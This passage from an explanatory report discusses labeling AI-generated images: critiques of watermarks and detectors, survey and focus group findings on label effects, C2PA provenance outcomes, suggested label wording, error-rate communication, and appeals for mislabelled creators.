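Some critics expect widespread marking to backfire even if the marks work. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that people will place false confidence in content marked as genuine. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), objects that a label showing only whether someone used AI puts non-native speakers and disabled people who rely on these tools in the same category as deceivers.

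Both objections have some supporting evidence. Feng and colleagues, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that people confused the credibility of a picture with that of the provenance record attached to it, which is close to Ziv's concern. The lower perceived accuracy in the UK sample supports the stigma objection, as does the finding that half of the focus group participants said an AI label would make them see the content more negatively. None of these findings shows that marking does more harm than good overall.

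Several focus group participants thought a flawed labeling system was better than none. Of the survey participants who had seen labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. But this support is not evidence that labels work, and the measured benefit was a modest gain on false claims with AI pictures.

Whether that gain outweighs the losses depends on the mix of posts. In the survey, which had equal numbers of all four kinds, labels slightly lowered overall discernment. They could well improve it in a feed where most deceptive posts use AI pictures. In October 2023 they would probably have done more harm than good overall, because Poynter's fact-checkers found that most misleading war images were real footage from other places or years.

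The human rights group WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but warns that signed records can expose the people who make them. Masnick quotes its example of a filmmaker whose editing software attaches the account holder's name to every export, including a clip meant to be anonymous. People in that position have good reason to strip the record, but they will lose credibility for doing so if viewers come to regard unsigned files as suspect.

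### How to word a result

Hardly anyone opens the explanation behind a label, so the label's few words have to convey the meaning. According to Epstein and colleagues, people correctly associate "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but take "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intends to mislead. A tool that reports "manipulated" after a hash mismatch therefore implies that someone meant to mislead, even if the only change was a platform's compression.

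Researchers also distinguish labels that say how content was made from labels that warn of harm. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues found that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but that a plain AI-origin label had little effect on whether people meant to engage with them. Harm warnings are better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, but they would also do more damage if applied to a genuine photograph, so a platform needs stronger evidence before it uses one.

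The C2PA outcomes already distinguish between a valid record, an invalid record and no record, and public wording should do the same. The right-hand column below gives illustrative wording, which nobody has tested on users.

| What the software found | Wording that claims too much | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest | "Authentic" | "Unchanged since [name] signed it" |
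| Hash mismatch | "Tampered" | "Changed since signing. Sharing apps often cause this." |
| No manifest or watermark | "Unverified" | "No information about origin" |
| Record of a small AI edit | "Made with AI" | "Part of this picture edited with AI" |
| High detector score on a poor copy | "Generated by AI" | "Inconclusive. This copy is too compressed." |

Even careful wording can fail. Vít points out that a missing record doesn't prove fraud but expects some platforms to treat it as suspicious anyway. Meta's vaguer label "AI info" avoids the false claim in "Made with AI", but viewers can't tell from it whether AI made the whole picture or removed a speck.

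Stating an error rate would help only if readers could tell from it how likely a flagged picture is to be AI-made. People may think "99% accurate" means that a flagged picture is 99% likely to be AI-made, when the share of correct flags may be half that. "About half of the pictures we flag like this turn out to be AI-made" is harder to misread, but the platform has to know its base rate of AI-made pictures to say it. Some focus group participants worried that a probability would be difficult to interpret, while one group thought it would let people decide for themselves. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for experiments on whether stating the risk of mislabelling changes people's judgements.

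The consequences should also match the evidence. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector score may be enough to queue a file for review yet far too weak for a public accusation, and that decisions must stay open to correction. Focus group participants likewise wanted creators to be able to appeal. An appeal works best when the photographer can submit the original file, because a reviewer can then check whether the flagged copy differs from it by more than compression. Even if the platform corrects every copy, screenshots of the old verdict will keep circulating unless the correction is just as easy to share.
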